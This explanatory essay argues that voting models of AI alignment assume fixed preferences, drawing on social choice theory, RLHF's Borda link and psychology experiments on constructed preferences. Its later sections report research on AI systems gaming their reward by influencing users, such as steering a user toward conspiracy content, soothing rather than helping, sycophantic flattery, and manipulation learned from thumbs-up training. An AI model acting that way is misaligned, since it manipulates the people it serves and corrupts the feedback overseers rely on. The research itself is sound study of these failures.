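# Constructed and Changing Preferences as an Objection to Voting Models of AI Alignment

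## What voting models of alignment take as given

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend and value. Nobody can write down everything about how a chatbot should behave, so developers rely heavily on people's reactions. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer trains the system on many such picks. People often pick differently, so some step in the training has to turn conflicting judgments into a single standard of behaviour. Some researchers have proposed voting models of alignment, which treat that step as an election with the judgments as ballots. One objection to these models is that people may have no settled preference until someone asks, and may change their preferences afterwards, sometimes because of the AI system itself.

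### Preferences, profiles and voting rules

Voting models borrow their concepts from social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one collective decision or ranking. A preference here means a ranking of the options. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow required that a person be able to compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them, and that the comparisons be consistent, so that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

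A preference profile lists every participant's preferences, and a voting rule is a function that maps each profile to a winner. Parkes and Procaccia (2020), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, write the rule as f: Lⁿ → A, where L is the set of all possible rankings, n is the number of people and A is the set of options. In an example from List (2017), *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, three voters choose between two options, x and y. If the profile is (x, x, y), majority rule selects x.

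### How comparisons become a reward model

Voting models of alignment mostly concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Raters, the people whose comparisons or scores serve as training data, see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model to these answers, a separate model that gives every response a score, r. The developer then trains the AI system to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original system.

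The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response y to response z as

P(y over z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen. Fitting the reward model means looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

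This works well if raters agree apart from random error. If they really disagree, there may be no set of scores that reproduces every pairwise result, so the fit has to compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe this compromise in a theorem whose core goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Given unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward, meaning that each response can take any score independently of the others, the fitted scores rank responses exactly by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its average share of wins against the other candidates, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted the method for elections in the eighteenth century. The rankings match because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average share of wins equals its actual one, and the predicted share rises with its fitted score.

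Standard RLHF contains something close to a voting rule, the Borda count, whether or not its designers intended it. Real reward models share parameters across responses, so the match with Borda can fail, and a model can even give a response a lower score than one that every rater likes less.

### An example with 100 raters

Suppose 100 raters compare three responses, A, B and C. Forty rank A over B over C, 35 rank B over C over A, and 25 rank C over B over A. Sixty raters prefer B to A and 75 prefer B to C, so B's average share of wins is 0.675. B wins because A's average is 0.40 and C's is 0.425.

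Now the developer rewords the instructions, and 20 of the 35 raters who ranked B over C over A switch to A over B over C. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by describing the same options in different words.

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with A over B over C | 40 | 60 |
| Raters with B over C over A | 35 | 15 |
| Raters with C over B over A | 25 | 25 |
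| Score of A | 0.40 | **0.60** |
| Score of B | **0.675** | 0.575 |
| Score of C | 0.425 | 0.325 |

A now wins, with the same people and the same rule. (Halpern and colleagues also allow for comparisons of a response with itself, which they count as ties. Leaving these out changes the scores but not their order.)

The Bradley-Terry fit changes with the wording in the same way. Under the first wording, with A's score set at 0, C scores about 0.07 and B about 0.77. The fitted model then gives B a 68% chance of beating A, when the true figure is 60%, and a 67% chance of beating C, when the true figure is 75%. These errors cancel, so B's average across the two pairs is correct at 67.5%, as the theorem requires. Under the second wording, A scores about 0.07 higher than B.

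How easily the winner changes depends partly on the voting rule. Nineteen switches are enough to change the Borda winner here. Many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this yields the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. Under that rule, 11 switches are enough. If only first places counted, A would win under both wordings.

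Training then makes the system's behaviour reflect the result. In the idealised case, the final probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(βr), where β measures how hard the developer optimises. With β at 5, training under the first wording multiplies the odds of B against A by about 46, while training under the second multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.4.

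### The fixed-input assumption

Anyone who says that option B won because the raters want it assumes that the raters already had rankings before the vote. This is part of the fixed-input assumption, which is that the set of rankings, called the profile, exists beforehand and isn't changed by asking the raters for it, by the voting rule, or by the outcome.

Arrow stated a version of this assumption openly. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which founded the modern theory, he assumed that "individual values are taken as data" and that the decision process cannot alter them (quoted on Quotewise, a quotation site). He called this the standard view in economics, but noted that the economists Veblen, Clark and Knight had denied that it was realistic. He also recognized that if the method of choice can affect people's values, it becomes much harder to say what it means for one method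 to be better than another. In the example of the 100 raters, the right winner is B according to the profile from the first wording and A according to the profile from the second. There is no other profile, fixed in advance, by which to judge between the two procedures.

Arrow's 1950 article includes a similar idea in its definition of preference. The chooser decides how every possible pair of options compares before learning which options will be on offer.

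Arrow's framework assumes only that the voting procedure does not itself change people's preferences. Arrow let people rank options by any standard, including fairness to others, so he did not assume that they are selfish. He also allowed preferences to vary. A voting rule has to give an answer for every admissible profile of rankings, and some of his conditions concern what should happen to the collective ranking when individual rankings change. Economists call inputs that the procedure does not affect exogenous, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses that word for the usual starting point of social choice theories. The paper reverses the construction by treating one person's decision as the aggregate of many social influences on that person.

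### Where the assumption enters alignment work

The alignment literature makes this assumption through one piece of notation. Halpern and colleagues write Pₓ(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a random rater from the population prefers response y to response y′ on prompt x, and they treat raters' answers as samples of it. Most of the methods in their survey take this quantity as their only input. It is defined by the prompt, the two responses and the population, and not by the wording of the instructions, the response format, or the AI systems raters have been using. In the example above, a random rater prefers A to B with probability 0.40 under one wording and 0.60 under the other, but the notation allows only one number.

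The Bradley-Terry formula allows for random error, where raters sometimes pick the lower-scoring response, and these errors average out with enough comparisons. But if a wording moves 20 raters in the same direction, hiring more raters does not remove the effect, because the wording pushes their answers the same way.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, write that social choice theory commonly assumes that the options are fixed and finite, that each voter gives full information about all of them, and that voters and their preferences are fixed. The first two assumptions fail in RLHF, since the possible responses are unlimited and each rater sees only a few. Dai and Fleisig therefore rebuild the voting rule so that it scores responses no one has rated and draws its voters from a wider population. But each voter in their model still has fixed preferences over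 the features of a text.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make the broader case for voting models in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper that draws on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They want social choice theory to help decide which people give input, over which options and in what format, and how developers should combine and use the answers. RLHF as practised already settles these questions, though in their view rather opaquely. One of their proposals replaces the single rater with a jury. Each member ranks the candidate responses, and an explicit voting rule merges the rankings before the developer trains the reward model. Another trains a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, then aggregates the predictions for a representative sample. In the most radical version, the system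 would hold such a simulated vote for every prompt.

All of these designs take rankings or ratings as input and specify how to use them. Conitzer and colleagues concede that elicitation, the procedure for getting people to state a preference, often rests on the idealisation that people have "well-defined and consistent preferences". They cite research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral implications. They leave open whether developers should correct for such effects. Doing so would require a model of the "true" values behind the answers, and they are unsure whether these correspond to anything real. They also worry that someone could use the power to correct answers to remove inconvenient ones.

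### How the input can fail to be fixed

The assumption can fail in several ways, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Consider again the 20 raters who switched.

Respondents asked to choose between A and B may have had no preference. In that case, they answered only because the form required it, and the wording of the question swayed their choice. An answer from someone who holds no view on the question is called a non-attitude. A voting rule that takes 20 non-attitudes as input treats them as 20 real opinions.

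Or they may have cared about several things, such as accuracy and tact, that favoured different responses, and the wording brought one of these to mind. In that case they reported a constructed preference, one they formed from whatever considerations were salient when the developer asked. Psychologists have studied this process in many experiments. Such raters mean what they say under either wording, so it is hard to maintain that one wording measured their view and the other distorted it.

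The AI system can also change what people want. Suppose the developer trains it on the first count, and the raters spend a year with answers in the style of B and come to like them, or to tire of them. Their preference was influenceable, meaning that the system's behaviour could change it. The next profile might then record what the raters want with perfect accuracy and still be partly a product of the last result. Parkes and Procaccia describe something similar in online campaigning, where members of an advocacy group usually change their preferences once the group takes up a cause.

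Finally, people change their minds after reflecting, learning something or talking it over. List contrasts voting on existing preferences with a mixed procedure, in which people deliberate first and then vote on preferences that the discussion may have changed. Here the raters do have preferences, and the change need not come from manipulation. But they have an earlier ranking and a later one, and a voting rule can take either as input. Whoever runs the procedure has to decide on other grounds whether to count a person's immediate answer or her reflective preference, the one she holds after information, time and thought.

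## The view that people form preferences when they are asked

The best evidence against the fixed-input assumption comes from behavioural decision research, the experimental study of how people judge and choose. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) explains that the experiments test whether people already have a ranking. If they do, two descriptions of the same options should produce the same ranking, and so should two equivalent ways of asking. Psychologists call these requirements description invariance and procedure invariance. From around 1970, Slovic and others devised experiments in which both failed.

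Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. He illustrates this with a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, whose view Slovic applies to preferences, says they are nothing until he calls them. The main rival view is that preferences exist beforehand, like body temperature, and that people report them with some error.

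### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes experiments with pairs of bets that had nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later put a price on each bet separately. Anyone with a single underlying ranking should give the higher price to the bet they chose.

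Many people did the opposite. This is called a preference reversal, where a person favours one option when choosing and the other when pricing or rating the same pair. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of them priced the long shot higher. In a second experiment, participants named buying prices, and in a third, 14 students played the bets for money.

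| Share of answers | Selling prices, imagined | Buying prices, imagined | Selling prices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, priced it higher (a) | 8.5% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher (b) | **42.5%** | **27.1%** | **32.1%** |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher (c) | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chose the long shot, priced it higher (d) | 45.9% | 34.1% | 38.1% |

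Carelessness would not produce this pattern. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet with probability p, in both tasks, and that they misreport their preference at some fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The four shares must then satisfy

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side can never exceed 0.25, but the right side is about 0.29 in the first experiment and above 0.25 in the other two. The closest possible fit, p = 0.5, would also require the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, but in the first experiment one was about 14 times as common as the other. The test assumes that people misreport equally often whichever bet they prefer. The students were also not indifferent between the bets, since they rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4 and gave ratings as high for choices they later reversed as for those they kept.

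In the experiment with real money, each student made every choice and named every price three times. Before the final answers, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones and invited them to reconsider. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once. The experimenter then pointed out the inconsistency to these 11 and pressed them to remove it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave in only when the experimenter demonstrated a money pump, a cycle of trades in which they would buy the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safer bet and sell that at their own lower price, losing points each round. Two refused to change anything. Most of the 11 therefore accepted that their answers ought to be consistent, but they made them consistent under increasing pressure from an interviewer, so it is hard to treat the revised answers as rankings they had held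 all along.

Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino and reported the results in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. According to Slovic, for one typical pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safer bet set a higher price on the long shot.

Economists had good reason to doubt these findings, since their theories assume that people choose what they most prefer. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. They listed 13 objections and possible flaws, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid special incentives, controlled for income and the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted.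 Other economists raised the payoffs or put the cash on a desk in front of the participant, and still found a substantial number of reversals.

Preference reversals eventually declined in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic writes that Chu and Chu eradicated them, as did Cox and Grether. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that Cox and Grether reduced them.

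### Changes of wording and irrelevant numbers

The bets test procedure invariance. The best-known test of description invariance is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at two universities chose between two programmes to combat a disease that would probably kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

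Of the students who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. If the groups were otherwise alike, the wording determined the answer of at least half the students. A majority vote would have selected the certain programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people then seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain programme looks better. When the reference point is that nobody dies, each further death also counts for a little less. The deaths of 400 people then seem more than two-thirds as bad as the deaths of 600, so the gamble looks better. People also tend to give moderate and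 high probabilities too little weight, which strengthens both effects. On this account, the wording supplies the reference point, and people cannot evaluate the programmes without one.

Even a number that people know is irrelevant can affect their answers. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real sale. On average, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

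But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The overall level of the valuations is arbitrary, but people adjust sensibly from it, so the results look as if they came from stable preferences. The researchers suggest that a person who lacks a firm value settles on an answer to the first question and then keeps later answers consistent with it.

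Rankings of similar things seem robust to this effect, but rankings that require a trade-off between unlike things are open to influence, so a voting rule that uses only rankings isn't necessarily safe from it. The students' rankings within each category hardly changed. In another of the experiments, participants set a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and the starting number changed the price but not where they placed the noise in a list of annoyances. A further experiment found arbitrariness in choices that didn't involve money. Fifty-nine people sampled the noise and a drink made of Gatorade and vinegar. Half considered a hypothetical choice between a medium-sized drink and one minute of noise, and the other half between the same drink and three minutes. They then made a long series of real choices between drinks and noises. On average, the one-minute group preferred the noise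 to the drink until the noise lasted 82 seconds, and the three-minute group until it lasted 162 seconds. Going by these averages, the groups would rank a drink and two minutes of noise in opposite orders.

In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even when they have just sampled it.

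### How people put an answer together

Researchers have traced many of these effects to how a question directs attention. In the 1971 study, Lichtenstein and Slovic compared 49 pairs of bets. More people priced the long shot above the safer bet when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, but the size of the prize did not affect which bet they chose. Possible losses affected choices but not prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic infer that people who set a price start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjust it down too little. People who choose have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature.

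Slovic describes a later experiment with Tversky and Kahneman that narrowed down the cause of the reversals. The researchers looked at how people whose preferences had reversed chose between each bet and a cash sum that lay between their two stated prices. Someone who had priced the long shot above that sum, but chose the sum over the bet, had overpriced the bet. Nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone. Only 10% came from circular preferences, in which a person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

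Slovic draws two principles from this work. The first, compatibility, is that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Replacing cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to convert into a price, cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%. The second, prominence, is that people give the most important feature more weight when choosing than when adjusting numbers to make two options equal. In one study, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

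Prominence matters for public decisions because people tend to look for a reason they could defend when they choose. When Irwin, Slovic and colleagues asked people about cleaner air and a better computer, 41% of them chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. RLHF collects both comparisons and scores, which may conflict in the same way.

Political scientists reached similar conclusions from opinion surveys. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when chance alone would have produced 10. Answers about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business were about as closely related four years apart as two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds,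 the relation should have weakened with time. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on the issue and that everyone else answered more or less at random. He called these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this literature to RLHF in *Position*. They add that respondents often give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that adding a "don't know" option can change survey results dramatically.

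John Zaller gave a different account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He held that most people have many relevant considerations in mind, often conflicting, and answer from the few that occur to them at the time. Suppose a rater has six considerations that favour response A and four that favour response B. Three of the ten come to mind at random, and she picks the response that most of those three favour. She picks A two-thirds of the time. If the developer asks her twice, with a new random three each time, she gives the same answer 56% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin. If the instructions always bring one of the considerations for A to mind as one of the three, her chance of picking A rises to 83%, although her beliefs have not changed.

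So a person who gives unstable answers may still have reasons for them. This rater's answers to repeated questions look almost the same as those of someone with a non-attitude, but her reasons favour A on balance. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe a spectrum with non-attitudes at one end, where answers contain no information about a person's values. Constructed preferences are further along because they contain partial information about what the person considers important.

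### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when a result does not match what they wanted. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

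Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. They detected at most 26% of swaps, even counting those they said afterwards they had suspected. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Independent judges found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

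This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the bets or the disease problem. The participants did choose, and they may have had a real preference for the face they pointed to, since some gave reasons that fitted only that face. The stakes were also trivial. But the experiment does undermine a common defence of elicited preferences, that we can trust an answer if the person can explain it. Researchers have since tried the same kind of swap on people who rate AI outputs. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the group behind the face experiment, found that people rejected the face they had wanted when they reached it through a wrong movement, and that their later preferences changed as well.

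### What exists before the question

Slovic limits his claim that people construct preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. In those cases, he writes, people use whatever strategy makes the decision manageable rather than reading their preferences off a "master list". They may rely on the most important feature, for example, or ignore what the options have in common. With Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein, he had therefore argued that people who design surveys about environmental values should work as architects, helping respondents build a defensible answer, and not as archaeologists uncovering one that already exists.

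Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) describes a range of assumptions about how far people's values are already formed. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning a considered answer to almost any question. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must infer the rest when asked. In between, they have stable views on some aspects of a question and not on others. Fischhoff thought articulated values were more likely where a topic is familiar, matters to the person and has been widely discussed in public. A researcher who wrongly assumes articulated values may record meaningless answers and impose a single perspective through the question. A researcher who wrongly assumes only basic values may give unnecessary help, which can shake people's confidence in views they had already settled.

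The experimental record fits a position between Fischhoff's extremes, partly because some of the famous effects have proved smaller than they first appeared:

- Preference reversals are the most secure. They have survived decades of hostile testing, and the markets that removed them applied far more discipline than a survey does.
- The disease problem replicates, but the effect is weaker. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ran it with 36 samples of participants and found an effect about half the size of the original.
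- The effect of arbitrary numbers on prices has weakened most. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found little of it for ordinary goods and lotteries. When Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with the unpleasant noise, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

Preferences are most stable when people know the options and have often chosen between them. Some economists take this to mean that people discover their preferences through practice. But in the original experiments by Ariely and colleagues, the arbitrary number participants saw at the start continued to affect their prices through nine rounds. When participants bid against each other in groups, the bids within each group converged, but on a level that depended on the number its members had seen. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that its members had preferences beforehand.

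Some of the judgments people make when rating AI responses are more like choices between familiar goods than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other. They expect more trouble with judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where raters may be weighing different kinds of considerations against each other for the first time. They suggest four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts behaviour, and fits with the person's related attitudes.

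### The argument from construction

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from this research that asking people for their preferences influences how those preferences form. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether the responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them.

1. The outcome of a vote is what the voters already wanted only if the profile records rankings that they held before the vote.
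2. On many questions about how an AI system should behave, people have no ranking of the options until someone asks.
3. In those cases people construct a ranking as they answer, and equally reasonable ways of asking lead them to construct different ones.
4. There is no earlier ranking that could show which of the constructed ones is correct.
5. The rule therefore has no independent input on these questions. If f is the voting rule, e is the way of asking and R(e) is the profile it produces, the outcome is f(R(e)), and whoever chooses e has a share in choosing the outcome.
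6. So a developer cannot justify the outcome merely by saying that the rule found what people already wanted.

The experiments directly support the third premise, at least for bets, prices and policies. The second premise is harder to establish, because we would expect answers to change with the question if people had no ranking, but also if they had one and some ways of asking distorted their reports of it. Telling these explanations apart depends largely on whether researchers can identify a distorted report without already knowing the true ranking.

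The fifth step may also be too strong. The rater with six considerations for A and four for B had no ranking before she was asked, but she already had the considerations, and they did not come from the developer. If most people are like her, or have the few basic values that Fischhoff describes, a vote has some independent input. That input could be enough to rule out responses that conflict with almost everything a person cares about, while the way the question is asked would still decide between more closely matched responses.

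## The view that AI systems shape the preferences they learn

The second form of the objection is that AI systems can change people's preferences after the vote. The argument from construction does not depend on that influence, and this second form would hold even if every rater began with firm and complete preferences. Training a system on one profile of preferences can change the next, because some people come to want different things as they use the system. A developer who defends the system by pointing to its satisfied users must explain why their satisfaction counts in its favour, since the system helped produce it.

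Ordinary elections also change what voters want. People who opposed a smoking ban, for example, may come to like it after living with it. But a legislature picks from a short list of options, whereas training searches a vast range of possible behaviours for those that score well. People supply the scores, so one way to get higher scores is to change what those people want, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

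*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raised satisfaction more than encouraging good habits did. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. Whether the assistant served her well or manipulated her depends on whether it is judged by her final preferences or her original ones.

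### A decision process whose scorer can change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, s, and the system takes an action, a. The world then moves to a new state, s′, with a probability that depends on s and a, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The goal of training is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total score over a horizon of H steps. R never changes, so the model contains a version of the fixed-input assumption.

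Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- a set of states of the outside world, s;
- a set of cognitive states, θ, which cover anything in the person that affects how she evaluates the system, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences;
- a set of actions, a;
- a separate reward function, R_θ, for each cognitive state;
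- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next pair (s′, θ′) from the current s, θ and a.

At each step, the system's action helps determine both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. She may therefore score the next action differently than she would have before. The model does not specify which reward function should score each step. It could be the one she has at that moment, the one she had at the start, or one she would have had under a different policy.

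Carroll and colleagues use "reward function" to mean what the best available learning method would infer from a person in a given cognitive state. It can therefore include the effects of tiredness, false beliefs and temptation. They would prefer to separate these effects from real changes of preference, but doubt that anyone can do so completely.

Carroll and colleagues argue that keeping one reward function and treating the person's cognitive state as part of the world may seem simpler, but only hides the choice of which of her preferences count. The natural reading of such a function is that she scores each step by the preferences she has at the time, and their main example shows why that is controversial.

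### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content puts him in an influenced state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing leaves him in his natural state, or returns him to it. His scores depend on his state:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
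| Bob in his influenced state | −100 | 100 |

Each row also covers hypothetical cases. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. In his influenced state, he wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops being one.

Now suppose Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the time. The system gets -100 for the first showing, because he is still in his natural state, and 100 for every later one.

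| Total score after | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | **10** | **20** | 30 | 40 |
| Always show the content | −100 | 0 | **100** | **200** |

The best policy leaves Bob alone if the horizon is one or two steps, but immediately turns him into a conspiracy theorist if the horizon is three steps or longer.

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his two reward functions have no optimal policy in common. To pick a policy, someone has to decide how much weight to give each version of Bob.

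Most people would probably side with Bob in his natural state, but the numbers do not justify that choice. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for the story of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would hesitate, or side with Diana in her energised, influenced state. No formula that uses only the numbers can both protect Bob from influence and let the trainer nudge Diana.

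A voting rule whose only input is a profile has the same limitation, because a profile records how people rank the options but not how they formed those rankings. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate preference changes, which alignment should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may ignore, and adds that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change.

### When changing people pays

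Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise, so Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that always does nothing. They call the way a person's reward functions would change under inaction her "natural reward evolution", and a policy influences her if it makes her reward functions change differently. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person. The definition doesn't require intent, so it includes influence that is only a side effect of pursuing something else.

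Their theorem about long horizons covers a simple class of cases in which the person starts with one of two possible reward functions, some action switches her permanently to the other, and nothing happens at random. Suppose the system can earn a higher average score per step after the switch than it ever could without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises her total score, with each step scored by the reward function she has at the time, will switch her. Any loss from switching occurs only once, however large it is, while the gain recurs at every later step. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because doing nothing restores his natural state, but the arithmetic works in the same way. The theorem concerns optimal policies, so it does not show how often training would find them.

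Shortening the training horizon helps in some cases, because a system can't learn to exploit a change that takes ten steps if its training covers only five. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now and erodes her trust later, so training with a one-step horizon counts only the gain. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon could reward a system for fostering addiction.

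It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender picks each video to maximise predicted watching time for the whole session, and its developer keeps retraining the predictions on new data. Each choice looks short-sighted, but under ideal conditions the choices converge on those of a system that plans for the whole session.

### Eight objectives

No planning horizon removes every incentive for an AI system to influence people's preferences, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the system, which differ in whose evaluation should count.

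| Objective | What the system maximises | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total of the scores the person gives each step at the time | The person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it | Often rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward (resembles RLHF) | The total of the scores she would give every step at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all her earlier objections, so it gives influence the freest hand |
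| Initial reward | The total of the scores she would give every step at the start | Later changes in her scoring bring no direct gain | Can lock in her first preferences, or change her anyway |
| Natural shifts reward | The total of the scores she would have given at each step if the system had done nothing | Allows for ordinary growth | Gives up on helping her grow further, and can still reward harmful influence |
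| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her natural evolution unchanged | Rules out influence | Also rules out good influence, and may leave little except inaction |
| Myopic reward (resembles RLHF) | Her score for the next step only | The system cannot plan to profit from changing her | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards influence that pays at once |
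| Privileged reward | The total according to one reward function that the developer considers correct | Works if the developer chose well | Someone has to make that choice, and the system may still change her away from it |
| ParetoUD | No single total. The policy must do at least as well as inaction by every reward function, and no other such policy may improve on it by one without doing worse by another | Leaves no version of her worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

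RLHF appears twice because the comparison depends on what counts as a step. If each step is a token (a word or piece of a word), RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater judges the response only after reading all of it, when anything in the text that swayed her has already had its effect. Flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission can therefore raise the score. Carroll and colleagues offer this as one way to understand sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. If each step is a whole reply, standard RLHF resembles myopic reward, because it maximises the score of the next reply only. On both readings, influencing the rater within a single reply can still raise the score.

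The comparisons are loose, and they assume that the state of the world reveals the scorer's cognitive state, that people in the same cognitive state change in the same ways, and that training covers the full range of cases. Where these assumptions fail, the reward model blends the judgments of many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues treat such a blend as a privileged reward, although nobody chose it on its merits.

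The incentive also depends on who does the scoring. In standard RLHF, raters often judge text that the developer produced for rating, so the direct incentive is to influence the raters, not the wider public. If a developer trains on users' own ratings, the users become the voters, and the direct incentive is to influence them. Carroll's (2024) talk on follow-up experiments, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, described how training a model to earn users' thumbs-up produced manipulation aimed at particular users. How far deployed systems change what people think is a separate empirical question.

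### Locking in the first answer

Initial reward resembles the simplest voting model, in which a developer holds one vote, trains a system on the result and releases it. It also looks safe, because if only the original preferences count, the system seems to have no reason to change them.

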